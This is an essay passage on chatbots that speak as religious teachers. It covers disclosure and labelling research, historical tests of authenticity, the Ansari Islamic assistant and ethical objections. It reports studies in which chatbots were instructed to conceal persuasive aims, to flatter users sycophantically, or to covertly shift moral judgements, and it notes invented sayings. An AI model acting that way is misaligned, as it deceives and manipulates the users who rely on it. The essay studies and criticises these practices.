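Gallegos and colleagues suggest that a text full of evidence is persuasive whoever wrote it, which would explain their result. But in at least one case, people followed an AI's advice when it gave no evidence or argument. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) repeated their experiment on pushing a stranger off a bridge to save five people, but removed the arguments from some of the advice. When ChatGPT recommended the push and gave reasons, 70% of participants approved of it, compared with 27% when it argued against. Without reasons, the figures were 77% and 23%. The results were similar when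 the advice came from "a moral advisor", and none of the differences between advice with and without reasons was statistically significant.

This helps to settle whether people were following the arguments or simply the recommendation, which their earlier experiment left open. Krügel and colleagues think that moral dilemmas are so uncomfortable that people welcome any advice that lets them escape. Even among people who followed the advice, ChatGPT received lower ratings for moral authority than the human advisor did, 2.79 against 3.19 on a scale from 0 to 6 when the advice came with reasons.

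Labels work better when the AI origin of something is a reason to doubt that it happened. In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-generated images. Every label they tried reduced belief in the posts' claims. In the first of their two experiments, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations and a "manipulated" label by 0.27, which are small but real effects. A photograph loses its value as evidence of an event if a machine made it, whereas an argument for paying athletes is just as good or bad whether a person or a machine wrote it.

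Even a clear warning leaves much of a fake video's influence intact. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three experiments with 673 people. The first two used a deepfake of a local official admitting to taking a bribe, and the third used one of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. In the second experiment, 86.5% of people who saw the deepfake without a warning considered the official guilty because of what he said. Among those told beforehand that this particular video was a deepfake, 47.1% still did, compared with 10.4% of those who saw a version with noise covering the incriminating words.

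Some of the people who ignored the warning may not have believed it, but in the first experiment, 28 of the 52 people who saw the warning and agreed that the video was fake still relied on it to conclude that the official was guilty. That may have been sensible, because the official existed only in the researchers' story, and a participant could have assumed that the fake confession was there to tell them what he had done. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. A believer watching an AI-generated Krishna has no such reason to treat the video as part of a researcher's story.

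*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a study of 1,250 British adults, which used a deepfake video of a witness accusing a politician of a hit-and-run. A warning that the content was "likely to be false" reduced the video's influence but did not remove it. The witness was more convincing with an Indian accent than with a British one, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They suspect that flaws in synthetic speech are harder to hear in an unfamiliar accent. If so, the Jesus Interactive avatar's Aramaic accent may make it more convincing, since very few listeners know how such an accent should sound.

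### Telling users what the operator wants

A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study saw the same AI label with more information below it. The added text stated that the chatbot had been instructed to change participants' opinion, named the position it would defend, and quoted the prompt, including the order to conceal its aim. Support for the policy rose by only 6.3 points in this group, about half as much as in the other groups. Participants argued more with the chatbot in their heads and found it more manipulative. They did not leave early, and on average they sent slightly more messages than people who had seen no label.

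This is the strongest result in favour of disclosure, but it may not apply fully to simulated teachers. The card revealed both an attempt at persuasion and an order to hide it. The order may have put people off as much as the attempt did, and the study cannot separate the two effects. The operator of a simulated Buddha might have nothing as damaging to reveal. Text With Jesus already discloses one instruction, because users choose which Christian perspective it takes, and hardly anyone would feel tricked to learn that the Catholic setting produces Catholic answers.

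General warnings about a chatbot's behaviour have been less successful. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified. Some participants saw no banner, some saw one saying only that the chatbot was an AI, and the rest saw one adding that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". One version of this last banner also said that such behaviour harms relationships and well-being.

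The plain AI banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The stronger warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less and consider it less objective. But people who had seen them were about as convinced as everyone else that they were right in the quarrel, and about as willing to apologise.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain the results. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told people exactly which opinion the chatbot would push, so they knew what to resist. Ibrahim and colleagues warned only that the chatbot might agree too readily. Their chatbot also said what people wanted to hear, and it is harder to argue against a chatbot that agrees with you. Their participants may also have thought the warning applied to other people rather than to them. In their first experiment, Krügel and colleagues found that people thought the advice had swayed the other participants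 more than themselves.

Confiding in a simulated teacher about a quarrel is closer to the situation that Ibrahim and colleagues studied than to a debate on tax policy. So a banner saying "This Buddha may be too agreeable" would probably do little for the woman and her sister. A more specific disclosure, such as "The company has told this chatbot to support your side of any dispute", might work better, though nobody in either study saw one like it.

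Users are unlikely to notice on their own that a chatbot has been instructed to shift their moral judgements. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which 53 people discussed moral scenarios with two chatbots, one of which had such instructions. That chatbot shifted judgements towards both strictness and leniency, and the shift was larger two weeks later. Participants did not notice the attempt and found both chatbots equally likable and convincing. The sample is small, so the size of the effect may not hold up. But if the two chatbots seemed so similar, only the operator could have told participants which one had been instructed to change their minds.

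Operators have a reason not to disclose their full instructions. People who saw the full instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. An operator could also publish a flattering summary of the prompt that leaves out the line about upselling. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that intent disclosure should be binding and open to audit. They cite as a model the EU's rules on political advertising, which require an advertisement to name its sponsor.

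### Telling users which words are wrong

Many chatbots carry a notice that AI can make mistakes. Research on history films suggests that such general notices help little. In *Using Popular Films to Enhance Classroom Learning* (Butler, Zaromb and colleagues, 2009), students read accurate texts about historical events and watched film clips that contradicted the texts on some points. When asked about the texts a week later, students often gave the film's false version.

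Before the clip, some students received a general warning that it might contain inaccuracies, but this made no difference. Others received a specific warning, which The Learning Scientists' *Benefits and Perils of Using Movies in Education* (2016) says both described the error and corrected it. This greatly reduced the number of false answers. WashU's press release, *Historical movies help students learn*, quotes Butler as saying that a specific warning "completely negated" the effect, but the published abstract reports only a substantial reduction.

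In a 2012 follow-up, Umanath and colleagues told some students to watch for inaccuracies in the films, but they picked up as much misinformation as the others. A student who does not know how a battle ended cannot tell that a film has it wrong. The result counts against the common advice that users should simply think critically about what a chatbot tells them.

The equivalent for the woman with the quarrel would be a note beside the reply: "The Buddha is not known to have said this. For a related teaching, see verse 5 of the *Dhammapada*, on ending hatred by giving up hatred." The note would correct the attribution and give her a real verse to read. A teacher can preview a film and list its mistakes, but a chatbot composes a new reply for each user, so a person or program would have to check each reply before it appeared. Citations are the usual attempt to solve this problem, and they help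 only if they are accurate.

General warnings can also do harm. In the second deepfake experiment, Clark and Lewandowsky showed some people a genuine video after a general reminder that deepfakes exist. These people were less sure of the official's guilt than viewers who got no reminder, although they were no more likely to call the video fake. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against such reminders because of the distrust of everything that they encourage. A notice that a simulated Jesus "may make mistakes" could likewise lead a user to doubt the Sermon on the Mount as much as an invented proverb.

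### What carries over to religious teaching

Almost all these experiments concern politics, crime, personal conflicts or history lessons. To judge what they imply for simulated teachers, it helps to return to the two conclusions a user may draw: that the advice is good and that the tradition teaches it.

The evidence for the first conclusion is fairly consistent. People who knew that an AI was advising them were about as likely to accept its views on policies, a moral dilemma and their own quarrels as people who did not know. There is no obvious reason for advice about forgiveness to be different. A user who reads "Forgive your sister" can judge the advice on its merits, and an AI label is not an argument against it.

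The second conclusion is a claim of fact, which makes it more like the misleading photographs, so an identity label might help more here than the persuasion experiments suggest. But the label could fail for a different reason. A machine-invented photograph shows nothing real, but a machine can quote a genuine discourse, so a user told only "This is an AI" still has to guess whether the words are scripture. Source disclosure therefore matters more for this conclusion.

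Religious users may also react differently to the label itself. The sermon experiment by Jackson and colleagues comes closer to testing this directly. American Christians found a text less credible when they were told that an AI had written it. This suggests that an identity label can weaken a religious message, but the comparison was with a human preacher, and an AI speaking as Jesus may not lose as much credibility. The study also measured the sermon's credibility, not whether readers thought it represented Christian teaching.

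Labelling a prayer assistant as AI could make it more appealing to some believers. *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026) reports that some participants, knowing the assistant would be a machine, liked the idea because it seemed impartial and private, and stood outside their social circle. Others, who also knew this, doubted that it could be impartial and worried about misleading or cult-like influence.

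Any of these disclosures could become less effective as people get used to it. Participants in the experiments saw a label once, for a few minutes, but someone who consults a simulated teacher every morning will see the same banner hundreds of times. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that even their intent disclosure may lose its effect this way.

Researchers could test this directly by showing people the same replies from a simulated Buddha with different disclosures, then asking separately whether the advice is good and whether Buddhism teaches it. Some replies should contain genuine sayings and others invented ones. If a label lowered belief in both kinds of saying equally, it would make users more sceptical but no better at telling which words were the Buddha's.

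## Checking whether a saying belongs to a teacher

A note telling users that the Buddha never said something is only as reliable as the research behind it. Scholars have tried to separate a teacher's words from other people's for more than two thousand years. They ask who passed a saying on, compare it with texts they already accept, judge whether it is good teaching, or look for words and facts from the wrong century. All four methods have failed at times, and the failures help show which could work on a chatbot.

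### Chains of named narrators

A hadith traditionally comes with an isnad, the list of people who passed it on. It typically runs from the compiler through his teacher, and that teacher's teacher, back to a companion of the Prophet. In *Sahih Muslim Introduction 27*, part of the preface to one of the most respected Sunni collections, the early scholar Ibn Sirin recalls that at first people did not ask for these lists. After civil strife divided the Muslims, people began to say "Name for us your men", and took hadiths only from narrators they considered orthodox.

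Brown (2021), in *Authenticating Hadith and the History of Hadith Criticism*, compares the scholars who graded narrators to newspaper reporters, who ask how reliable a source has been and whether anyone else confirms the story. Critics came to trust a narrator whose reports kept matching those of his teacher's other students, and became suspicious when he alone reported something. *When God Created the Intellect*, on the Leiden Arabic Humanities Blog, quotes the historian Christopher Melchert as saying that isolated transmission "is usually a sign that something is wrong".

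Each person in the chain also had to have been able to hear the saying from the one before. The eighth-century scholar Ibn al-Mubarak heard a hadith about praying and fasting on behalf of one's parents. He agreed that both men named in its chain were trustworthy, but the earlier of them had lived too late to hear the Prophet. He compared the gap between that man and the Prophet to a desert that would kill the animals crossing it. He added that nobody disputed giving charity on a parent's behalf, so he was rejecting the attribution, not the wish to help one's parents.

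Nuh ibn Abi Maryam, a scholar of the same century also known as Abu Isma, circulated hadiths about the merits of each chapter of the Quran. He said he had them from Ikrimah, a pupil of the Prophet's cousin Ibn Abbas. According to Islam Q&A's *A baseless hadith about the virtues of some soorahs of the Quran*, when someone asked him why Ikrimah's other students didn't know these hadiths, Nuh admitted that he had made them up to draw people back to the Quran and hoped God would reward him for it. He was exposed by a comparison with Ikrimah's other students, and checking the reputations of Ikrimah and Ibn Abbas would not have been enough because both were respected authorities.

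Other forgers attached an invented chain to a real saying. Amr ibn Ubayd, a theologian of the rationalist Mutazilite school, wanted to cite a hadith condemning those who carry weapons against Muslims. His opponents already accepted the hadith as authentic, but he had no chain of his own for it. According to Brown, Amr claimed to have heard it from his teacher, who had never transmitted it. Neither a false chain nor an impressive one proves whether a saying is genuine. Brown thinks forged chains were probably more common than forged sayings.

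Even a warning about forgery changed as people passed it on. Yahya al-Qattan, one of the founders of hadith criticism, said that he had never seen the pious more dishonest in anything than in hadith. *A Famous Report About Pious Fabrication in Hadith* (Little, 2022) compares the surviving versions and traces this wording back to Yahya with some confidence. But one version credits the remark to a different scholar, and another adds a word that narrows it to ascetics. The translation Brown gives also mentions asceticism, so it seems to follow the altered wording. These changes date from the early ninth century onwards, when scholars were already writing hadiths down systematically.

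Critics considered a hadith's content as well as its chain of transmission. In a study of early books on unreliable narrators, Brown found that critics often rejected a report because of what it said but described the problem as a fault in the chain. According to Brown's *Even If It's Not True It's True*, mainstream Sunni scholars still allowed hadiths graded unreliable as evidence on subjects outside the core areas of law, though a stricter minority objected.

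### Agreement with accepted texts

Early Buddhists had a test that gives much less weight to the speaker's credentials. In Ancient Buddhist Texts' *Mahāparinibbānasuttaṁ*, an account of the Buddha's last journey, the Buddha describes four situations, known as the great references. A monk may say that he heard a teaching from the Buddha himself, from a community with its elders, from several learned elders, or from only one. In every case, his listeners should neither welcome nor scorn the teaching. They should learn its exact words and compare them with the Discourses, the collected teachings, and the Discipline, the rules for monks and nuns. If the words fit, the listeners may accept them as the Buddha's. Otherwise, they should conclude that the monk learned the words badly and abandon them.

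A monk who says "I heard this from the Buddha" must therefore pass the same comparison as one who heard it from a single elder. That makes the test useful when witnesses have died or cannot be found. But someone who knows the discourses well can forge a new one that agrees with them. The compilers knew that discourses could be imitated. A Fistful of Sand's *Putting Words in the Buddha's Mouth* (2017) quotes a discourse that condemns monks who rely on "badly acquired discourses whose phrasing is a semblance" of the correct phrasing.

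The result also depends on which texts the listeners already accept, so the same saying could pass in one school and fail in another. The Belgian scholar Étienne Lamotte compared versions of the test in an appendix, translated into English in *Maha Prajnaparamita Sastra* (Chödrön, 2001). One Chinese version adds that a saying must not contradict the nature of things. Another requires agreement with two further authorities, the Abhidharma (systematic works on doctrine) and the precepts.

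In Access to Insight's translation of the *Abhasita Sutta*, an early Buddhist text, the Buddha says that two kinds of people slander him: those who credit him with words he did not say, and those who deny words he did say. A checker that rejects every unfamiliar saying would make the second mistake.

### Whatever is well spoken

A different Buddhist principle judges a saying by its quality. Its best-known early form is in the *Uttara Sutta* (Access to Insight), where the god Sakka asks the monk Uttara whether the lesson he has just given is his own or the Buddha's. Uttara describes a crowd carrying grain away from a great pile in baskets and cupped hands. If asked where the grain came from, they would say it came from the pile. In the same way, he says, "whatever is well said is all a saying of the Blessed One".

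The comparison with grain suggests that the monks speak well because they draw on what the Buddha taught. The rest of the story supports this reading, since Sakka then recalls the occasion on which the Buddha had given the same lesson. People often read the saying more broadly, to mean that any wise remark counts as the Buddha's, whoever made it.

The broader meaning is explicit in 84000's *Inspiring Determination* (2021), a translation of a scripture from the Mahayana, the branch of Buddhism that spread through East Asia and Tibet. The scripture sets four conditions for a discourse. It must be meaningful, agree with the Dharma (the Buddhist teaching), reduce defilements such as greed and anger, and teach the benefits of nirvana without adding to the faults of samsara, the cycle of rebirth. Listeners should regard any monk, nun or layperson whose discourse meets these conditions as the Buddha.

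Lamotte points out that this reverses an older statement. The emperor Ashoka had declared in an inscription that everything the Buddha said was well said, which does not imply that everything well said came from the Buddha. Lamotte describes how the reversed rule helped Mahayana Buddhists defend many new scriptures. When opponents objected that the Buddha had never spoken these texts, scholars answered that the texts led to enlightenment and must therefore be his word. *Inspiring Determination* predicts that critics will call such teaching "the product of your own cleverness" and suffer bad rebirths for rejecting it, a warning that discourages people from asking whether the Buddha actually said it.

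"The word of the Buddha" can be a judgement about a text's value rather than a claim about who composed it. A community that uses the phrase this way isn't deceiving itself, but the phrase misleads anyone who takes it as history. Wildmind's *“Whatever is well said is the word of the Buddha.” Maybe not* reports that people tell its writer, who also runs a site called Fake Buddha Quotes, that the Buddha was too spiritual to mind being misquoted. The *Abhasita Sutta* suggests that he would have minded. The principle can help a reader decide whether a saying is worth following, but other evidence is needed to show whether the Buddha said it.

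### Language and history

In 1690 the English diplomat Sir William Temple praised a collection of Greek letters attributed to Phalaris, the tyrant who ruled the Sicilian city of Acragas in the sixth century BC. Temple thought only a real tyrant could have written with such force. The classical scholar Richard Bentley answered him in 1697, and at greater length in 1699, by checking the letters against what historians knew of the period. The letters mention a town founded more than two and a half centuries after Phalaris died, and cups named after a potter who worked long after him. They are also written in the Greek of Athens, although people in Acragas spoke Doric. Bentley concluded that a much later writer had composed the letters, and scholars agree.

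Temple had judged the author's character from the style, while Bentley had looked for things that Phalaris could not have known. Bentley did badly when he later relied on his own sense of style. In his 1732 edition of *Paradise Lost*, he argued that an editor had tampered with the blind Milton's poem. He proposed hundreds of corrections, which hardly anyone has accepted.

The method also works only if the forger made mistakes. Mahayana scriptures are hard to check this way because, as Drewes (2021) explains, their authors set them in the Buddha's lifetime and left few clues to when they wrote. For most, the only firm date is that of the first Chinese translation, which shows only that the text existed by then. *Inspiring Determination* first appeared in Chinese in the sixth century, about a thousand years after the Buddha.

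### Serapion reads the Gospel of Peter

Serapion was bishop of Antioch from about 190. *The Church History of Eusebius* preserves part of what he wrote about a gospel under Peter's name that Christians in nearby Rhossus were using. On a visit there, he found people quarrelling over the book. In the *Fragmenta*, he admits that he told them "let it be read" without having read it through. He assumed that everyone in Rhossus was orthodox and saw no reason to keep up a quarrel.

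He changed his mind after hearing that some of its readers held heretical beliefs. He then borrowed a copy from a group that valued it and read the whole text. Most of it agreed with what he regarded as the Saviour's true teaching, but he found some additions and listed them for the congregation. Eusebius did not copy the list. Part of what is probably the same gospel was found in an Egyptian grave in the 1880s. In this fragment, the cross follows Jesus out of the tomb and speaks.

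Serapion used more than one test. He argued from transmission when he said that the church rejects writings falsely inscribed with the apostles' names because "no such writings have been handed down to us". He also compared the book's content with accepted teaching to list the additions. He went back to the book because he was suspicious of its readers, which by itself would have been a poor reason to reject it. But he read it and told the congregation which parts were wrong. This was more useful than a ban, and it was possible because he and the congregation had the same book.

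### The four tests on one reply

The simulated Buddha told the woman who had quarrelled with her sister, "Whoever forgives first is already free." This saying is short enough to put through all four tests.

A machine-generated saying has no chain of narrators. An operator could record which model produced it, under which instructions and on what date, but nobody in that record heard the Buddha or learned from someone who had. The question that exposed Nuh, whether anyone else reports the saying, is still useful. Answering it would require searching the Buddhist collections, since a second reply from the same model is not independent evidence.

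Bentley's method helps little here. The sentence mentions no town or potter that could be dated, and the operator has asked for a voice that sounds like the Buddha's, so a convincing style shows only that the chatbot followed its instructions. Readers can still catch larger errors, as when a Jesus chatbot introduced itself as the second person of the Trinity.

The sentence does fairly well by the standard of *Inspiring Determination*. It is meaningful and may make her less angry. But if it passed this test, she would learn only that the advice serves Buddhist aims, not whether the Buddha gave it.

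Comparing the saying with accepted texts is more informative. The advice to forgive fits the fifth verse of the *Dhammapada*, on giving up hatred, and the sixth, on how quarrels cease among people who understand that they will die. The promise that she will be "already free" fits less well, at least if she takes freedom in the usual Buddhist sense. In the early discourses, liberation requires the end of craving, hatred and delusion, and making peace with a sister is at most a step towards it. The comparison therefore supports the advice but shows the promise to be exaggerated, and it can be made without knowing how the model works.

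The Buddhist scholar Peter Skilling writes in *Scriptural Authenticity and the Śrāvaka Schools* that "texts achieve authority through use". Monks recited the discourses together for generations, and if one monk changed a line, others knew the original. No test can remove the difference between that shared use and the woman's reply, which has had one reader.

### Ansari

Of the four tests, comparison with accepted texts is therefore the easiest for developers to build into a product. The best-documented attempt is Ansari, the Islamic assistant that Kadous and Olsen tested in JaleesBench. Its developers, Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues, described it in *Ansari* (August 2026). The name means "the helper", after the people of Medina who sheltered Muhammad. Ansari's instructions define it as an Islamic assistant in the Sunni tradition, so it speaks about the Prophet and does not claim to be him.

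When a user asks a question, the model, currently Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, decides whether to search before it answers. It can search the Quran, hadith collections, an encyclopedia of Islamic law of about 18,000 pages, and an encyclopedia of commentary on the Quran. Each search returns passages with details such as a verse's number or a hadith's collection, number and grade. The model may then search again, up to ten times per question, before it writes an answer with references. A typical conversation costs the project about ten cents.

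Ansari's system prompt contains its editorial rules. Ansari may use only hadiths that its searches return, and it may not credit a ruling to a scholar without a specific reference. Where scholars legitimately disagree, it should present the main positions without declaring one correct. If a user is in a mental health crisis, it should give helpline numbers first and encourage the user to contact a local imam or community. The project publishes the whole prompt with its code, which is the kind of intent disclosure the Jesus chatbots lacked, although users have to know where to look.

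By March 2026, Ansari had handled more than 140,000 conversations in over 25 languages. That total is a better measure of demand than of how many answers were checked. The first version had no retrieval, and search was added only around October 2024, so the total includes many conversations in which Ansari could not look anything up. About 65% of answers cite primary sources. Some of the rest will be greetings or help with lesson plans, which need no citation, but others may make religious claims without a reference.

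The developers also reviewed 1,914 pieces of user feedback and classed 85.5% as positive, 11.8% as negative and 2.7% as serious. They reported 28 serious cases, which is about 1.5% of the total, whereas 2.7% would be about 52 cases. The three percentages add up to 100, which suggests that the count is wrong or refers to a smaller set of entries. The rate is low either way, but feedback is a weak test of accuracy because users left roughly one entry for every 73 conversations, and a user who doesn't know that a hadith is false will not report it. The most common complaints were about problems anyone can notice, such as answers that looped or missed the question. In one serious case, Ansari gave the previous year's dates for Ramadan.

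Outside tests are more revealing. People who rated Ansari's answers to 34 questions during Ramadan found no invented content, the result Kadous and colleagues consider most important for their central claim. But a system that invented something in 8% of its answers would still have about a one in seventeen chance of inventing nothing in 34 answers. IslamicLegalBench tested an earlier configuration of Ansari on 718 questions and recorded hallucinations in 21.4% of cases, almost the same rate as for GPT-5 (21.3%) and slightly more than for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (19.2%). Those questions often call for legal reasoning, and a model can find the right passage but reason from it incorrectly.

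When a question contained a false assumption, Ansari challenged it 96.1% of the time, compared with 82.4% for GPT-5. This matters for anyone who asks about a saying the Prophet never said. The comparison does not show whether Ansari's searches, its instructions or its underlying model caused the difference.

Despite instructions to be even-handed, Ansari's answers to the legal questions in IslamicMMLU leaned towards the Shafi'i school, one of the four main schools of Sunni law. Ahmad (2026), in *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models*, warns that an invented report, a weak hadith and a well-established minority view may look equally authoritative in a chatbot's answer. Presenting the schools' positions side by side, with a reference for each, would let users see the disagreement and make a bias towards one school easier to detect.

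### Other ways to support checking

Ahmad compares 17 Islamic chatbots and finds that they differ greatly in what they disclose. Several cite the Quran and hadith, while IslamicGPT and Maarifa AI give no information about their sources. SheikhGPT, which speaks as a virtual scholar, discloses very little. The chatbot of the Fatwa Council of the United Arab Emirates answers common questions from a fixed set of approved texts. This limits what it can discuss, but officials can review the texts in advance.

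Saudi authorities have put robots in the Grand Mosque in Mecca that answer pilgrims' questions and can also connect them by video to a human scholar. This referral is better than a line advising users to consult an expert, because the scholar is available at once and can ask about details the pilgrim left out. It also restores a named person who answers for the ruling, which the isnad provided. Ahmad recommends that developers also give jurists a regular way to correct wrong answers.

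Among Christian systems, Magisterium AI answers in the third person and refers users to the Catholic documents it draws on. For Buddhism, a good model is 84000, a library that publishes English translations of the Tibetan canon. It gives every passage a permanent label and link, so that a person or a program can cite the exact lines. Its page for *Inspiring Determination* also has an AI-written overview, under a note stating that no editor has reviewed the overview yet, that it is not part of the scripture, and that readers should "quote the translation itself". A simulated Buddha could use a similar note to separate its words from scripture, but the note would break the illusion that the Buddha is speaking.

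### What a reference leaves open

A saying can be correctly referenced and still be forged. A chatbot could cite Nuh's inventions with the right page number if they were in the collection it searches. Ansari's search tool returns each hadith's grade for this reason, but users have to know what the grade means. A hadith that scholars tolerate in a sermon may be too weak to support a legal ruling. Likewise, an exact reference to a Mahayana scripture may satisfy a Tibetan Buddhist but give a Buddhist from Sri Lanka, whose tradition does not accept the text, no reason to believe that the Buddha said the words.

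Real verses also need explanation. *Canonicity* (2015) argues that in Buddhism, and in most religions with scriptures, the root texts become almost impossible to reach except through later commentary. A system can easily skip that commentary. In a sample of 22,081 conversations, Ansari searched the Quran in 51.6% and the encyclopedia of commentary in only 3.2%. The developers added the commentary last, which may explain part of the gap, and the model may have learned some interpretation in training. But users who want to check that interpretation will often have only the verse to check it against.

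A correct quotation can also be misapplied. For example, Ansari used a genuine hadith to justify fake messages between two siblings, but left out the hadith's condition. A program that compared the quotation with the source would have found no error.

Finally, users have to open the reference. Kadous and colleagues report how often answers carry citations, but not how often anyone follows them. Someone asking about a dying parent may not want to read a legal encyclopedia, and a verse number may reassure people who never look it up. An operator can make checking easier by printing the full passage next to the answer, along with the lines before and after it, where a condition or an exception is most likely to be.

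## Moral arguments for and against speaking as the teacher

Even if a simulated Jesus were accurate, quoting only the Gospels and citing the verse each time, some people would still object to a machine that says "I am Jesus Christ". They may think that it is deceptive or irreverent, that nobody gave permission for it, or that it makes money from devotion. Defenders answer that these chatbots help people whom human teachers fail to reach, and that believers have written speeches for holy figures for centuries.

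### Deception

Foust quotes Stéphane Peter, the maker of Text With Jesus, as saying that most users "see it for what it is". If so, the app is closer to theatre than to fraud, because few users are deceived about who is talking. But Peter gives no figures, and the head of ChatwithGod said that its users most often ask whether they are really talking to God.

Shalev Hani, who invented the monk Yang Mun, offers a weaker defence. When a commentator on X called Yang Mun deceptive, Hani replied that his company makes no fake promises or crazy claims, according to Columbia News Service. His reply does not address whether followers are told that the monk is artificial. Nikki Mirghafori looked for such a disclosure on Yang Mun's Instagram page during an interview with Religion News Service, which America republished, and could not find one.

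Users who know that a machine is talking can still be wrong about what the teacher taught. An operator who knows that the model sometimes invents sayings, yet presents every saying in the Buddha's voice, is partly responsible for that mistake. Museum staff who knew that some labels were false and left them all up would mislead visitors in the same way, even though the visitors knew they were in a museum.

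Leo XIV (2026) goes further in *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, writing that chatbots which imitate human feelings can be entertaining but are "also deceptive, particularly for the most vulnerable". He does not discuss chatbots that play religious figures, but his point would apply to someone who knows that nobody is there and still feels watched, comforted or forgiven. "Deception" may be the wrong word for this, since filmgoers also cry over characters they know are invented. The more serious worry is how an operator uses such feelings.

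Official Catholic teaching clearly condemns undisclosed characters such as Yang Mun. The Vatican's January 2025 guidance, quoted in USCCB's *Morality of AI depends on human choices, Vatican says in new document*, holds that "misrepresenting AI as a person should always be avoided" and that doing so to defraud people is a grave wrong. Whether this also condemns a labelled Jesus app depends on whether playing a part counts as misrepresentation. It would be hard to excuse a chatbot for not disclosing that it is a machine when a user sincerely asks who it is. Leo's message adds that companies should clearly mark AI-generated content.

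Protestant organisations have also raised the issue. In *AI has an 'impersonation problem', American Bible Society warns*, Giatti quotes Bryce Allison, the society's chief technology officer, as saying in August 2026 that the problem is "already here, not coming". This is one officer's warning and not a church ruling. Researchers who interviewed 28 religious leaders in Britain caution in Asia Times that it is very difficult to identify one official position on AI for a whole faith.

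### Irreverence

The Ten Commandments forbid making images to worship, and some Christians think an AI Jesus comes too close to doing this. *Where AI and the Bible Meet*, in Today's Christian Living, asks why anyone would seek an unseen Saviour when they could talk to "a tangible facsimile of Jesus". The article blames Satan for the technology, but a reader can share the worry without accepting that explanation.

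Christians have argued about images for more than a thousand years. In 787 the Second Council of Nicaea approved icons, reasoning that the honour people pay to an image passes to the person it represents. The Heidelberg Catechism, a Reformed Protestant text of 1563, rejects pictures in churches even as teaching aids, saying that God wants his people taught by living preaching and not by idols that cannot speak. An AI Jesus can speak, but that makes the problem worse, because it can misquote him. In icons, Christ often holds a book open to a verse that the painter has copied from the Gospels. A Christian who prays before such an icon can consistently object to an avatar that composes its own words.

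*The Imitation of Christ*, a fifteenth-century devotional book usually credited to Thomas à Kempis, is a Christian precedent for composing speeches for a revered teacher. In it, Christ speaks to a disciple in the first person for chapters at a time. Millions of Christians have read these speeches without thinking the author irreverent, so the first-person voice is not enough to condemn a chatbot. But à Kempis was a monk who had spent his life with scripture, and critics can check his text.

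Islam has a more specific prohibition. In a hadith that Muslim scholars consider among the best attested, the Prophet warns that whoever deliberately lies about him should expect a place in hellfire. Another hadith, in the preface to Sahih Muslim, counts anyone who passes on a report he believes to be false as one of the liars. A developer who knows that the model will invent some hadiths, without knowing which ones, is uncomfortably close to that, even if he never intended a lie. Good intentions would not help him much either, since hadith scholars rejected the excuse of some medieval forgers that they were lying for the Prophet and not against him.

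Muslim developers can avoid the problem by building a chatbot that doesn't speak as the Prophet, as Ansari's developers did. Shaykh AI draws on the teachings of the Sufi teacher Nurjan Mirahmadi. When asked who it was, it said it was neither a human being nor a spiritual authority, according to the Religion News Service report in America. A simulated Muhammad would be much harder to defend, because it would attribute every sentence it generated to him. Many Muslims would also object to any depiction of him.

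A common Hindu objection is that opening an app should not be enough to encounter a deity, or even a true teacher. Swami Sarvapriyananda was impressed by the chatbot trained on his lectures, but he told Religion News Service that "the teacher embodies the teaching" and passes it on as one lit oil lamp lights another. Verses in the Gita support his view. Krishna tells Arjuna to learn from people who have seen the truth, by honouring, questioning and serving them (4:34). He later forbids Arjuna to repeat the teaching to anyone without devotion (18:67), but anyone with a browser can get it from GitaGPT.

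In the Bhagavad Gita, Krishna shows Arjuna his cosmic form, then says that study, austerity and gifts cannot win that sight and only devotion can (11:53–54). A devotee might therefore meet Krishna anywhere, perhaps even through a screen. An article on the site Madan makes a similar argument by comparing technology to *murtis*, sacred images in which many Hindus believe a deity is present, and suggests that technology can also be a vessel for the gods. This is a good argument for treating a screen with reverence, but a weaker one for trusting the advice that appears on it, because *murtis* do not give advice.

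### Consent

An operator can ask a living teacher for permission, and the teacher can refuse. Catholic News Service's *Pope nixes 'virtual pope' idea, explains concerns about AI* reports that someone asked Leo XIV to authorise an artificial version of himself, so that anyone could have a personal audience with "the pope" on a website. He declined, and told his biographer Elise Allen that the pope was "high on the list" of people an avatar should not represent. He also feared that such projects create a fake world in which people no longer know what is true.

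Some teachers have agreed to be imitated by AI. Pastor Justin Lester made an AI version of himself to advise his congregation in Vallejo when he is unavailable, according to Christianity Daily's *California Pastor Creates 24/7 Digital AI Version of Himself*. In Deccan Herald's *Can God speak to us through AI?*, a rabbi named Fixler plays his congregation a sermon in an imitation of his own voice, then tells them that the words "may have sounded like my words" but weren't. A chatbot trained on his old sermons had written them. As Fixler made clear, permission does not make a model's sentences the teacher's own, but a teacher who has given permission can correct the machine in public or withdraw it from use.

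The dead can do neither. *Digital avatars and experimental generative AI* (Steenhuisen, 2025) describes a virtual Pope Francis that the Dutch company Watermelon launched in 2025, the year he died. Its co-founder Alexander Wijninga said the company was keeping Francis's "words and wisdom alive". That is a decent motive, and Francis left plenty of words to work from. But he had complained about deepfakes, including fakes of himself, though a labelled chatbot is different from a deepfake.

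People correct lies about the dead, which suggests that the living owe the dead at least accuracy. But accuracy can be a problem when a teacher said hateful things. In 2023 a team that included a pastor of the Evangelical Church in the Rhineland presented an avatar of Martin Luther, based on a portrait from 1528. Luther wrote viciously about Jews and urged rulers to burn their synagogues. Leaving this out would flatter him, but an avatar that spoke as he did would preach hatred in a lifelike voice. Steenhuisen reports that ChatGPT intervened when it flagged his language as inappropriate, so an American company's filter partly determined what the avatar said. A historian would quote the passages and explain them, which is hard to do while pretending to be Luther.

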